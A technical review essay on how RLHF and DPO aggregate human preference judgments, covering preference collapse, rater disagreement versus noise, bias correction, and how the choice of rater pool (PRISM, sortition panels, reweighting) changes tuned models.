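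Xiao and colleagues show that, even with a perfect reward model, the tuned model matches the proportions of people's preferences only if β is 1 and the reference model has no preference among the possible answers. They also prove that replacing the Kullback-Leibler divergence with another f-divergence does not remove the reference model's bias. They argue that stopping training early reduces the bias but cannot eliminate it, because the training target itself is biased.

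Preference collapse can therefore happen in two ways. A small β can exaggerate a modest majority, or a reference model can start out with almost no probability on one of the answers. In the second case, the answer stays rare at β = 1 unless the raters favour it almost unanimously.

To see how common the second case is, they took prompts from a public dataset, had a model write two answers to each, and compared the probabilities of the two answers. For both models they tested, the reference model usually gave one answer nearly all of the pair's combined probability. The reward model's preferences over the same pairs were much more evenly spread.

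This is weaker evidence of lost opinions than it looks. A model computes the probability of a text by multiplying the probabilities of its words, so longer texts are far less probable, and Xiao and colleagues suspect that differences in length explain much of the pattern. How often a model expresses a view depends on the total probability of all the ways of phrasing it. Two particular phrasings can differ in probability by a factor of a billion even when the model expresses the views behind them equally often.

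### Matching the raters' proportions

Their remedy removes the reference model from the objective. Preference-matching RLHF maximises

sum over answers y of π(y) × [r(y) − ln π(y)]

The second term is the entropy of the policy, which rises as its answers become more varied. The algebra is the same as before with β = 1 and no reference model, so the best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to e^r(y). For the direct and cautious answers, the odds are e^0.85, or about 7 to 3. Xiao and colleagues also show that no other kind of penalty makes this policy optimal for every possible set of scores. They derive a differential equation for the penalty as a function of the policy's probabilities, and its only solutions are −ln π plus terms that do not affect the optimum.

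The guarantee covers the reward model's proportions, which match people's only where the Bradley-Terry model describes people well. It is a poor fit for the five people who ranked three colours. The fitted scores would make a preference-matching policy answer "red" about 51% of the time, "blue" 38% and "green" 11%, although three of the five rank blue first and nobody ranks green first.

In practice, the plain version also produced bad text. Entropy rewards all variety, including nonsense, which reward models aren't trained to score. One sample answer kept repeating the word "thank". On OPT-1.3B, a small open model from Meta, the plain version's perplexity was 2,344, compared with about 7 for standard RLHF (perplexity measures how improbable the text is, and lower means more natural).

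A conditional version applies the entropy term only where the reference model's probability exceeds a threshold, and uses the ordinary pull toward the reference model elsewhere. This restores fluent text but gives the reference model back some of its influence. The guarantee does not cover a minority answer that the reference model hardly ever writes.

The researchers tested the conditional version on two Meta models, OPT-1.3B and Llama-2-7B, using a public dataset of 112,000 comparisons. For each test prompt, they generated two answers and measured the divergence between the tuned model's relative preference for those answers and the reward model's, with zero meaning a perfect match.

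| Model | Standard RLHF | Conditional preference matching | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, β = 1 | 2.23 | 1.57 | 29% |
| OPT-1.3B, β = 0.1 | 1.16 | 0.68 | 41% |

These are the best results for each model. At the other values of β tested, the best threshold cut the divergence by 13% to 26%. The remaining mismatch is also large. The better of the two improved models has an average divergence of about 0.69, which is what you would get if the reward model rated two answers equal and the tuned model always chose the same one.

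The OPT result is also weak evidence about minority preferences because of the target used. These tests compared the model with the reward model's scores divided by β, on the view that β might be correcting scores that are on the wrong scale. At β = 0.1, a model that turned a 70/30 split into 99.98/0.02 would count as a perfect match. The test therefore measures how much of the reference model's bias the method removes, but not the sharpening that a small β causes. The Llama result, at β = 1, does not have this problem. Neither test compared the model with a population of people.

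Xiao and colleagues published these results in 2024 on models that were small even then, and hoped that others would try the method on industrial ones. The closest later check is the work of Slocum and colleagues, who arrived at the same entropy term but kept the reference model, with a separate setting for each. If α is the weight on entropy and β the weight on the reference model, the best policy becomes

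output odds of A = (reference model's odds of A)^(β/α) × (p/(1 − p))^(1/α)

With α = 1 and β = 0.1, the answer that 30% of raters favour and the reference model gives 90% of the time makes up 35% of the output. This is much closer to 30% than the 79% or 0.2% that standard training gives.

They tuned Mistral-7B-Instruct with their method and compared it with ordinary DPO, raising the sampling temperature to make DPO's answers more varied. Their method gave a better trade-off between variety and quality on all nine combinations of measures. But it worked best at settings between the standard one and α = 1, where the output would be proportional, and quality had begun to fall by α = 1. They suspect that noise is partly responsible, because raters disagree on 37% of the comparisons in the dataset, and if much of that is carelessness, overweighting the majority corrects for it. The main experiments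 measured how varied the answers were, not whether the mix matched anybody's opinions.

Other researchers have tried to produce proportional output without a single reward score. *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment* (2025) proves that exact preference matching is impossible for a broad class of methods that train the policy as a player in a game against other policies. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) proposes inferring from the comparisons which mixtures of rater groups could have produced them, then aligning the policy in proportion to those groups.

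### How closely real training follows the formula

Actual training can stop short of the formula's end point, and it can also take a different path towards it. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026), a survey of preference-tuning methods, points out that DPO's pull towards the reference model holds only at the optimum and does not restrain the policy during training. A DPO run can therefore overfit more easily than standard RLHF, so stopping early does not guarantee a milder result.

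In *No Preference Left Behind*, Yao, Cai and colleagues (2024) observed minority preferences being lost during DPO in two small models, GPT-2 Large and Pythia-2.8B. They built synthetic dialogues in which the preferred opinions followed survey answers from the United States, Pakistan or South Africa, then tracked the gap between the implied scores of the chosen and rejected answers as training proceeded. The gap grew for majority opinions, but for the least common opinions it stayed negative and fell further.

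An accurate fit to a 70/30 split gives the minority's choices a gap of −0.85, so a negative gap is not in itself a fault. The stronger evidence is that the model's distribution of opinions moved further from the country's during training.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested the formula more directly in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* They took survey questions on which two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, gave different most-common answers. They then built eleven training sets in which one group's answers made up from 0% to 100% of the examples, in steps of 10 percentage points, and trained three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They trained some models only to imitate the examples, and trained others further with DPO (β = 0.1), GRPO (a form of reinforcement learning that compares the rewards of several sampled answers), or both.

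On questions that the training data covered with different wording, the models sided with the larger group more often than that group's share of the data, with an average excess that was usually about 12 percentage points. This is about halfway between matching the group's share and siding with it every time, which would have given an average excess of 25 points. On questions the data did not cover, the models still leaned towards the larger group, but by less than its share of the data in eight of nine cases. A single network has to handle every prompt, and it evidently cannot set the odds for each question separately, which the formula assumes it can.

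Two of Liu and colleagues' findings don't fit the formula well. Imitation alone amplified the majority about as much as the sequences that ended in DPO, though it uses no comparisons and no β. The sequences that ended in GRPO amplified it least, even though GRPO was run without a penalty for moving away from the reference model, and removing that penalty should in theory produce total collapse. They suggest that the training signal fades when most sampled answers agree, because the rewards then hardly differ.

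These rankings depend on a measure that counts only the model's most likely answer to each question. The amplification remained with full probability distributions, but Liu and colleagues warn that the order of the methods may change. The models amplified less when they reasoned in writing before answering, and their answers then roughly matched the proportions in the data.

The formula better predicts the effect of the starting model. When the data are split 50/50, the raters' odds are 1, so the output should match the reference model's, and DPO on balanced data left models close to their initial preference. If the reference model gives one side's answer 99% of the time, the formula predicts that at β = 0.1 the other side needs 61% of the data for the trained model to give both answers equally often. In the experiments, models with an extreme preference needed a clear majority of opposing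 examples to return to neutral.

A policy with the right proportions can still lose them when it generates answers. Applications usually sample with a temperature, a setting that sharpens the model's probabilities when it is below 1. If two one-word answers have probabilities of 70% and 30%, a temperature of 0.7 changes them to 77% and 23%, and a temperature of zero gives the majority's answer every time.

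Raising the temperature is not a practical way to undo a small β. Undoing β = 0.1 would take a temperature of 10, and Slocum and colleagues found that DPO models already produced non-words at 1.4.

Sampling can also favour an answer for reasons unrelated to anyone's preferences. In one experiment in *BA-DPO* (2026), a model signed its answers with a name. Before any preference training, it divided its probability about evenly between names associated with Black Americans and names associated with white Americans, yet 79% of the signed answers carried a name associated with Black Americans. Many of those names begin with the same few fragments, such as "La" and "Ta", so their probability was concentrated at the first step of writing the name. The sampler discards unlikely continuations, so it kept those fragments and cut many of the other names.

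## When raters disagree, is there a minority preference to lose?

The calculations so far assume that if 30% of judgments favour the cautious answer, 30% of people want cautious answers. But the same split would appear if every rater preferred the direct answer and chose the cautious one by mistake 30% of the time, in which case it would be right to take the majority vote. It would also appear if 40% of raters wanted the direct answer and the other 60% didn't mind and chose at random. In both cases, a model that always gives the direct answer would not go against anyone's preference.

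Real data probably mix error with conviction. Suppose that a share m of raters truly prefers the cautious answer, and that every rater picks the answer they don't prefer at a rate e. The cautious answer then receives this share of the judgments:

m × (1 − e) + (1 − m) × e

Several combinations of m and e give the same 30%:

| Slip rate (e) | People who prefer the cautious answer (m) | How often a rater who judges the pair twice gives the same verdict |
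|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30% | 100% |
| 10% | 25% | 82% |
| 20% | 17% | 68% |
| 30% | 0% | 58% |

Two different raters agree 58% of the time in every row, so comparing raters with each other cannot show which row describes real disagreements. The case against aggregation depends on the answer, because averaging discards a preference in the first row but only mistakes in the last.

### What raters disagree about

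*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examined the individual judgments behind two public datasets. In MultiPref, four raters compared each of about 10,000 pairs of answers. In HelpSteer2, which has about 12,000 pairs, three to five raters scored each answer from 1 to 5. The researchers called a pair contested if raters disagreed about which answer was better, unless every rater reported a tie or only a slight preference. By this definition, 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 were contested. Raters strongly preferred opposite answers in 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs.

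To find out why raters disagreed, the researchers drew up a list of causes from 100 contested pairs in each dataset. Three of the researchers then labelled 50 new pairs from each dataset. A pair could have several causes, and the table omits two causes that accounted for 5% or less.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
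| Ambiguous request | 20% | 22% |
| Taste in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Choice between two ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual taste, not mistakes. However, they inferred the causes by reading the answers and did not ask the raters. A difference in length, for example, is a plausible reason to disagree, but careless raters would disagree about the same pair. Slips alone could produce many contested pairs. If four raters share a preference and each slips one time in ten, at least one will disagree with the others on 34% of pairs. Slips are a less convincing explanation when raters strongly prefer opposite answers.

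Raters may also disagree because they interpret an ambiguous request differently. They might agree completely once they knew what the user meant, so a model that asked for clarification could satisfy them all.

### How reward models score contested pairs

The researchers then trained Bradley-Terry reward models, starting from the open model Llama-3-8B-Instruct. One version learned from the majority's label for each pair, and another from every rater's label. They tested both on 500 pairs held out from training.

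A model that fit the individual labels perfectly would give smaller score gaps to pairs that raters disagree on. With four raters, the gap would be zero for an even split, 1.1 for three against one, and much larger for a unanimous vote. The real models gave about the same gaps to contested pairs as to agreed ones, even when they were trained on every label.

One test measures how often a strongly contested pair has a smaller gap than an agreed pair. Guessing would score 50%. The models that learned from every label scored 44% on MultiPref and 49% on HelpSteer2, so the size of the gap was not a useful sign of disagreement.

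Learning from every label made the MultiPref model less confident overall. On pairs where raters agreed, it gave the preferred answer a 67% chance of winning, compared with 79% for the model that learned from majority labels. But if contested pairs also get 67%, policy tuning at β = 0.1 will favour one answer by about 1,200 to 1 whether or not raters agreed.

A network that scores new answers has to predict from the text whether people would disagree. It probably learns that people usually prefer thorough answers, without learning when they disagree about thoroughness. The text does contain some of the information needed to predict this, because a reward model that predicted a range of scores for each answer recognised contested pairs 62% of the time on MultiPref. It was also as accurate as the ordinary models at picking the answer raters preferred.

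Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Binary*, found a similar weakness in an older reward model. They asked three people to estimate how many out of ten users would prefer each answer in 150 pairs. The model's predictions correlated with these estimates at 0.80 when a question had one right answer, but at only 0.57 when it had several. The study was small, and it used three people's guesses to measure public opinion.

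AI judges may hide disagreement too. When Zhang and colleagues had a language model compare the MultiPref answers, it picked a winner in 74% of the pairs on which raters disagreed and 73% of those on which they agreed. On HelpSteer2 the figures were 57% and 65%. Developers who replace human raters with such a judge may collect confident labels on questions that divide people.

But these results are evidence of a lost minority preference only if the raters who disagreed actually preferred different answers. If everyone prefers the same answer and some raters made mistakes, a reward model should score that pair as decisively as one on which the raters agreed.

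### Answers that most raters accept

In the Malaysian study by Chua and colleagues, 20 participants saw three answers to each question and marked each answer as acceptable or not, with a short reason, instead of having to choose between them. Three participants judged each of the 107 questions. For 85 questions (79%), at least two answers were each accepted by two or more raters. A rule that keeps only the most accepted answer would discard the others.

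That figure isn't strong evidence of hidden diversity, because raters who accept most answers would produce it anyway. The participants accepted 65% of answers. If they had accepted answers at random at that rate, each answer would have had a 72% chance of winning at least two of its three votes, and about 80% of questions would have had two or more such answers. When all three raters had to approve, 21.5% of questions had several accepted answers, compared with about 18% expected by chance.

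The written reasons are more persuasive. One question was about showing solidarity with Gaza at work. All three raters accepted an answer that gave practical advice, and two also accepted one that weighed moral principle against career obligations, explaining that it balanced the two and offered realistic options.

Even so, discarding the second answer didn't suppress a minority preference, because two of the three raters approved of it and all three found the winning answer acceptable. The study shows that a single target can discard good answers, but not that it leaves anyone with a bad one. Three raters per question are also too few to distinguish a view held by 20% of Malaysians from one held by 40%, and without a trained model the study can't show whether the discarded answers would have disappeared from the output.

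Their objection to forced choices is stronger. In 70% of cases, a participant accepted more than one answer to a question, yet a standard comparison would have recorded a winner every time. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) treats this as a general problem, since disagreement in forced choices can come from lasting differences between people, raters with no clear preference, or both. Letting raters answer "about the same" would make it somewhat easier to tell these sources apart.

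### Are the judgments preferences at all?

Many engineers treat disagreement between raters as error to remove. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) reports estimated error rates of up to nearly 50% in public preference datasets. Labels with a 50% error rate would be no better than random, so either some of these datasets are almost useless or the estimates count differences of taste as mistakes. *CleanRM* (2026), which presents another method for handling noisy labels, accepts that an answer offering practical help and one offering empathy can both be reasonable.

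Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, make the more basic objection that "measurement validity is logically prior to preference aggregation", meaning that developers should check whether judgments express preferences before asking how to combine them. They draw on survey research from the 1960s onwards, which found that people often answer questions on which they have no opinion. Some give essentially random answers when asked again months later, and others form a view on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind.

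In PRISM, a dataset of ratings on a 100-point scale, researchers found 44 cases in which one person rated the same answer to the same question at least 15 points apart. One rater gave a chatbot's reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. The researchers judged that the rater had no real preference in 25 of the 44 cases and had formed one on the spot in 14. They selected these cases for being inconsistent, so the proportions don't show how often raters lack a settled preference. A rating can also move by 15 points without changing which of two answers the rater prefers.

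They then tested the effect of removing the least consistent raters from PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rated how harmful various requests to a chatbot were. They report that removing these raters changed the majority's verdict on whether a request was harmful for 18.6% of requests. In the supporting simulation, which drew five raters at a time, using only the more consistent half of the pool changed 17 verdicts, while using only the less consistent half changed 11.

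The weak point is the consistency measure, which doesn't use repeated judgments. It compares how much each rater's scores vary within one theme, such as privacy, with how much they vary across random requests. A rater who sees a big difference between mild and serious privacy requests can therefore look inconsistent, while one who condemns them all equally looks reliable.

The filter could therefore remove a point of view along with the noise. The less consistent half of the raters judged requests to be 13 points less harmful on average. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as a sign that unstable judgments bias results towards permissiveness. But the same pattern would appear if some people judged case by case and found fewer requests harmful. Demographics and political views hardly predicted who was inconsistent, but people who share a minority preference need not share a demographic group.

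Filtering raters also changes who is in the pool, so the result is evidence that the choice of raters affects the labels, whether the removed raters were careless or just more permissive. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

### Bias or taste

Some disagreements are stable but still unwelcome. If raters consistently prefer answers signed with a woman's name, a developer would probably not want the model to learn that. *BA-DPO* extends DPO to handle such cases. The developer names an attribute, such as length, and training estimates how strongly each rater favours it. When only answer A has the attribute, the model for rater k is

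P(rater k prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B) + θ_k))

where θ_k is that rater's bias. The policy learns from the scores, r, and the bias terms absorb the rest.

In a test with simulated raters who favoured women's names, ordinary DPO raised the probability that a signature used a woman's name from about half to 96%. With the bias terms, the probability ended between 49% and 55%. The researchers also tested answer length on MultiPref, which has real raters. DPO made answers 68 to 96 tokens (word fragments) longer, depending on the model, and the bias terms removed about half of the increase.

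Zhang and colleagues had counted length as a matter of taste when they studied the same raters. We can't tell from the votes which description is right. Suppose that raters choose the longer of two otherwise equal answers 73% of the time, a score gap of 1. Either length adds 1 to an answer's quality and the raters are unbiased, or length adds nothing and every rater has a bias of 1 towards longer answers. Both accounts predict the same votes, but at β = 0.1 they change the policy's odds of giving the long answer by a factor of e^10, or about 22,000.

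Comparisons show how raters differ from each other, but not how much of their shared preference is bias. By default, the method keeps the attribute as common as it was in the reference model. A developer can set another target. The researchers say this choice is normative and should involve the people it affects.

Treating a preference as a bias doesn't necessarily harm minorities. In MultiPref, the majority prefers longer answers, so correcting for length helps people who want short ones. But developers could harm a minority by correcting for something that mainly its members value, such as a regional dialect.

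### How to tell noise from a minority preference

The most direct way to check whether a rater's preference is stable is to show them the same pair again. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared two chatbot answers to their own past questions, one of which used personal information about them. Ten people repeated some of these comparisons three days later and preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 cases (68%).

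| First verdict | Same answer preferred again | Implied slip rate | People behind a 30% minority of such verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Much better" | 34 of 46 (74%) | 15% | 21% |
| "Slightly better" | 17 of 29 (59%) | 29% | 2% |

The last two columns apply the simple slip model from the start of this section. They are rough, because the sample is tiny and a change to "about the same" counted as a disagreement. But they suggest that minority votes mostly reflect real disagreement when the preference is strong, and may be mostly noise when it is slight. Developers can't tell these cases apart if they record only which answer won.

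Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5% to 8% of items, with at least 20 other items before each repeat. They estimate a 5% repeat rate would add $250 to a $5,000 project. They suggest at least 15 to 20 repeats per rater, which is enough to catch someone answering at random but not to rank careful raters. If a rater's true consistency is 80%, 20 repeats could easily give a measured consistency anywhere from 60% to 95%.

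Repeats also don't reveal errors that raters make consistently. One rater may always take "helpful" to mean informative, while another takes it to mean supportive. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that stressful working conditions could push many raters' judgments in the same direction. They have no data showing this, but if it did happen, adding more raters working under the same conditions would not average out the bias.

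Rater identifiers allow a second check that doesn't need repeats. Suppose each rater judges 20 different pairs of direct and cautious answers. If the 30% of choices for the cautious answer come from random slips, most raters will choose it around six times. If they come from conviction, about 30% of raters will choose it nearly every time and the rest almost never. Public datasets often lack identifiers, but MultiPref has them for 227 raters, who made an average of about 136 judgments each, not counting ties.

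*NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) presents a statistical model that uses rater identifiers together with group labels. It assumes that each group has one true answer to each question, and that each rater either gives their group's answer or answers carelessly. In simulations with an 80/20 split between two groups, the model recovered the smaller group's answers much better than majority voting did when the groups often disagreed. Its estimates of each rater's carefulness correlated at 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for a similar model without groups.

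This test favoured the model because the simulated raters behaved as the model assumes. The approach also depends on choosing groups that differ in their preferences. If people who like caveats are scattered across every demographic group, the model would treat their judgments as carelessness. Ivey and colleagues mention that developers could instead group raters by how they judge.

Raters' stated reasons can help when neither check settles the matter. Ivey and colleagues describe earlier research that used raters' explanations to separate errors from valid disagreement. A reason such as "too long for a yes-or-no question" shows what the rater cared about and that they read the answer. But people can give a sensible reason for a preference they have only just formed, so a reason is better evidence if they give it again on another day.

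## Does changing only the raters change the model?

A researcher who wants to change only the raters has to know who made each judgment, and most public preference datasets leave that out. The main exception is PRISM, which Ghafouri and colleagues searched for inconsistent ratings. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries and asked about their age, gender, ethnicity, religion and education, and about how they wanted an AI model to behave. Each person then had about six conversations with chatbots. In each one, they wrote an opening message, saw answers from up to four of 21 models, and rated each answer from 1 to 100 on a slider that didn't show the number. The conversation then continued with the model they had rated highest.

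PRISM recruited samples of 300 people in both the UK and the US, matched to census figures for age, gender and ethnicity. Elsewhere it set quotas so that no region would dominate. Coyne distinguishes representative pools from diverse ones, which contain a wide range of relevant differences. PRISM as a whole is diverse, while its UK and US samples are meant to be representative. Even those two samples have limits, because all the participants spoke English and took part through an online research platform.

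### Choosing a model for other people

Different groups of PRISM raters ranked the 21 models differently. Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among US participants than overall, one of Meta's Llama models ranked seven places lower in Asia, and Mistral 7B ranked seven places higher in Africa. Random samples of 100 people often disagreed about which of the top ten models was best, so some of these differences are noise. Participants also chose their own topics, so a group's ranking depends on what its members asked about as well as what they like.

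*Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) used a much larger sample. It had 23,404 people in the UK and US compare 28 models, and weighted the results to match the census. On average, a model's rank within an age group was 2.8 places away from its overall rank, compared with 1.5 places for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Many of the lower-ranked models were too close to separate, which inflates the average shift. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first overall, with a 95.6% probability of being the best model. Americans under 35 put Mistral's Magistral Medium first, so a developer who asked only them would have picked a different winner. Americans over 55 put Magistral fifth, and Britons over 55 put it tenth. The three researchers work for Prolific, which recruits research participants, so they have a commercial interest in showing that samples matter.

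A different ranking matters more if it decides which model everyone gets. Kirk and colleagues (2024) tested this by repeatedly drawing 100 people from the US sample, picking the model that those people rated highest on average, and measuring how well it suited the whole sample and various parts of it. Some draws were representative, and others contained only men, only white people or only people aged 45 and over.

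Groups of men chose models that suited the whole sample less well than the models representative groups chose. Groups of white people chose models that suited the whole sample at least as well as the representative groups' choices, but suited non-white participants worse. This loss did not show in the average over the whole population because most of the population is white.

The rule was the same in every draw, so the difference comes from the raters. But choosing from a fixed list of 21 models is a limited test, since tuning can produce a model that isn't on the list. Everybody also got the same model under this rule, and no choice of raters could make one model suit everybody well. When US participants saw the most popular model next to three others, they picked it at most 45% of the time.

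### A citizens' panel of raters

Sana and colleagues went further and trained models on different sets of PRISM raters. They picked a panel by sortition, the lottery method used for citizens' assemblies. The target population was US adults, with quotas for ethnicity, religion, marital status, education, employment, gender and age. Each category's share of the panel had to be within 10% of its target, so a category with 50% of the population could have 45% to 55% of the seats. The quotas applied to one attribute at a time, so a panel could have the right numbers of women and pensioners without including any women pensioners.

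Many panels can meet such quotas, and the lottery picks one. To avoid leaving anyone in a scarce category with almost no chance of a seat, the algorithm first raises the lowest chance of selection as far as the quotas allow, then the second lowest, and so on. Two raters with the same seven attributes always have the same chance. The largest panel that could satisfy all the quotas had 145 members.

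The researchers turned PRISM's ratings into comparisons by taking every pair of answers that a rater had scored differently at the same point in a conversation. They then used DPO with β = 0.1 to tune three Llama models, with about 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. They started from versions that had learned only to predict text, so that no earlier preference tuning would interfere. At each size they compared five versions: one tuned on the panel, one on the 230 raters in PRISM's US-representative subset, one on all 1,394 raters, one on all the raters weighted by their chance of selection, and one with no tuning.

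To score the versions, the researchers needed a standard that did not come from the PRISM raters. They used a constitution (a list of principles for an AI model) with 75 clauses, which an earlier project had drawn up with about 1,000 US adults, who contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 wrote 40 questions for each clause, or 3,000 in all. Every version answered every question, and GPT-5.2 ranked the five answers by how well they fitted the clause. It did this five times per question, with the answers in a new random order each time.

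The table gives the results for the 8-billion-parameter model. The last column shows how many of the four rival answers, on average, the judge ranked below the version's own.

| Tuned on | Raters | Comparisons | Times each comparison was used | Rivals beaten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel | 145 | 5,737 | 20 | 2.46 |
| PRISM's US subset | 230 | 9,541 | 12 | 2.12 |
| All raters, reweighted | 1,394 | 57,750 | 2 | 2.01 |
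| All raters, unweighted | 1,394 | 57,750 | 2 | 1.93 |
| Nothing | – | – | – | 1.49 |

In head-to-head comparisons, the panel version beat the full-pool version 61.8% of the time and the US-subset version 57.6% of the time. The reweighted version beat the unweighted one 52.0% of the time. The ranking was the same at all three sizes. Sana and colleagues conclude that making the training data representative brings a model closer to values that a representative public has endorsed.

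They also report that the order was stable across six aggregation methods, including the Borda count and the Bradley-Terry model. These methods only combine the judge's verdicts into a ranking, so this stability isn't evidence about the aggregation rule used in training. Every tuned version learned from its raters through DPO with the same β, which helps in testing composition because a difference between two versions can't come from a change of rule.

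### How much of the gain comes from representativeness?

The 61.8% figure is the most striking result and the hardest to interpret. The researchers trained every version for 3,538 steps, enough to go through the full dataset twice. The panel had a tenth as many comparisons, so the training used each one about 20 times. Repetition can make DPO fit its data more closely and move the model further from its starting point, whoever the raters are. It can also cause overfitting, so it isn't obvious whether it would help or hurt.

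Sana and colleagues partly checked for this. The panel version had changed more during training than the full-pool version, so they trained another panel version for only 2,200 steps, after which the two had changed by about the same amount. The panel version's lead over the full-pool version, measured in rivals beaten, shrank only slightly, from 0.53 to 0.50. But even the shorter run repeated each of the panel's comparisons about 12 times, compared with twice for the full pool, so most of the difference in repetition remained.

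A stronger reason for doubt is that their own proof implies the reweighted and panel versions target the same demographic mix on average. If that mix were the main cause of the gain, reweighting should have captured most of it. But reweighting produced 52.0% and the panel 61.8%, so the difference must come from something else, such as the particular 145 people drawn or the repeated use of a small dataset.

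The smallest model's results suggest the same thing. At 1 billion parameters, the version tuned on all the raters beat only 0.06 more rivals than the untuned version, while switching from all the raters to the panel added another 0.49. Rebalancing the pool's demographics seems unlikely to matter eight times as much as having the pool's judgments at all. A more likely explanation is that the panel's version learned more from its data. A version trained for the same number of steps on 145 raters drawn at random without quotas could have settled the question, but none of the five versions was trained that way.

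Reweighting is the cleaner test, because both versions used the same 57,750 comparisons twice and changed by nearly the same amount. The 52.0% has a 95% confidence interval of 50.6% to 53.4%, so the effect is probably real but small. The effect grew with model size, from 0.04 rivals beaten at 1 billion parameters to 0.08 at 8 billion. The panel's lead over the full pool did not grow steadily (0.49, 0.56 and 0.53). All the confidence intervals come from resampling the judge's verdicts, so they don't measure how much the results would vary with a different panel or a second training run.

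Even the 52.0% figure combines the effects of two changes. Without weights, raters who supplied more comparisons had more influence. The reweighted version first gave every rater an equal total weight, then applied the demographic weights. Both steps change the make-up of the pool, but only the second concerns how well it represents the US. If a few prolific raters had unusual tastes, the first step alone could have produced the whole gain.

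The panel is not very representative of the US, because Sana and colleagues applied their quotas to PRISM raters from every country. Only 56 of its 145 members were in the US, and another 27 were in the UK. A married, middle-aged graduate in Mexico could fill a seat meant for her American counterpart, although the two may want different things from a chatbot. The 230 raters in PRISM's US subset came closer to the stated population, yet their version lost to the panel's on a constitution that Americans wrote. Sana and colleagues suggest that their lottery covers scarce categories better than PRISM's quotas do. The panel version's smaller dataset could also explain the result.

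The standard also limits what the study can show about minorities. The constitution came out of a vote, so a high score means a model follows principles with wide public support. A model could score higher while becoming less likely to give the answers a minority prefers. The judge never saw who would read the answer, and the study reports no separate results for any group of people. Sana and colleagues therefore show that changing the raters can bring a model closer to a public consensus, by a small amount in their cleanest comparison, but not that it helps people who disagree with that consensus.

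### Controlled changes to the pool

Simulation can remove these complications, because the experimenter decides how raters differ. In *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*, Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025) started with 3,000 tweets that people had labelled as offensive or not. They invented a population split evenly between raters less likely than average to call a tweet offensive and raters more likely to do so, by up to 30 percentage points. They then trained small language models to predict the labels given by pools with different mixes of the two types.

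Models trained on labels from a pool with equal numbers of the two types were well calibrated, meaning that the predicted probability was close to the share of people who had called the tweet offensive. Models trained on labels from a pool with three times as many raters of the less sensitive type were poorly calibrated, and the error grew as the difference between the two types increased. But the models' accuracy on the yes-or-no question hardly changed.

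Some arithmetic explains how both can be true. If the two types of rater differ from the average by 20 points in opposite directions, the nine-to-three pool lowers the expected share of "offensive" labels by 10 points on every tweet. A tweet that should get 80% gets 70%, and one that should get 30% gets 20%, so the majority label stays the same for both. It changes only for the few tweets that should get between 50% and 60%. A chat model tuned with a small β follows the majority label more closely than the proportions, so the formula linking pool share to output share predicts that most changes to the pool would leave its answers the same.

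Eckman and colleagues then corrected the pool by copying labels from the under-represented type of rater until the proportions matched the population. Survey organisations use similar weighting when too few young people answer a poll. For offensive language, the corrected pool performed almost as well as a truly balanced one, without any new raters.

The correction did less for hate speech, which was rare in the data. Models trained on the balanced pool were often worse calibrated than the others, and copying labels did not help. When the researchers kept only the tweets on which the original raters were closely divided, the correction worked for both kinds of label. Unlike real developers, the experimenters knew each rater's type, and the types differed in exactly the way that mattered. Weighting by age or religion helps only so far as they predict what people prefer.

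### Training on one group at a time

*Whose Preferences?* (Lerner, Dorner, Ash and Goel, 2024) reports an early experiment with real raters, on fairness in content moderation. The researchers showed 1,000 people pairs of similar comments, often toxic, that mentioned different groups, such as two religions, and asked whether it would be unfair to delete one and keep the other. They used the 1,500 pairs on which earlier raters had disagreed most. Answers differed between raters under 38 and older ones, and between people with different levels of education. Republicans and Democrats did not differ significantly in their own opinions, though independents differed from Democrats.

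They then trained separate classifiers (models that sort text into categories) on each group's labels. To have enough data, they added labels from an older dataset, and they trained on what raters thought the average American would say instead of on the raters' own opinions. They repeated the training 20 times for each group with different random splits of the data.

On a shared test set, the accuracy of the classifiers differed significantly between groups when the researchers divided raters by gender, race or age. If each classifier had simply absorbed its own group's views, it should have predicted that group's labels best. There was no such pattern:

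| Labels to predict | Classifier trained on the same group | Classifier trained on the other group |
|---|---|---|
| Non-white raters | 55.6% | 58.4% |
| White raters | 66.5% | 58.1% |
| Raters under 38 | 60.5% | 55.0% |
| Raters aged 38 and over | 59.1% | 62.9% |

Guessing would score 50%, so all of these classifiers were weak. The training sets also differed in size and in how much the raters within each group disagreed. Either difference could make one classifier better than another even if the groups held the same views. The experiment is good evidence that the choice of raters affects a trained model, but it does little to show that a model trained on a group will serve that group.

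Lerner and colleagues also combined the group classifiers by majority vote, so that each group counted equally regardless of how many labels it had supplied. For 9 of 24 combinations of gender, race, age and politics, the vote was significantly more accurate than a single classifier trained on all the labels, and it was never significantly less accurate. Part of the improvement may have come from the voting itself, since several models that make different mistakes usually do better together than one does alone. Lerner and colleagues did not test a vote among classifiers trained on random groups of raters.

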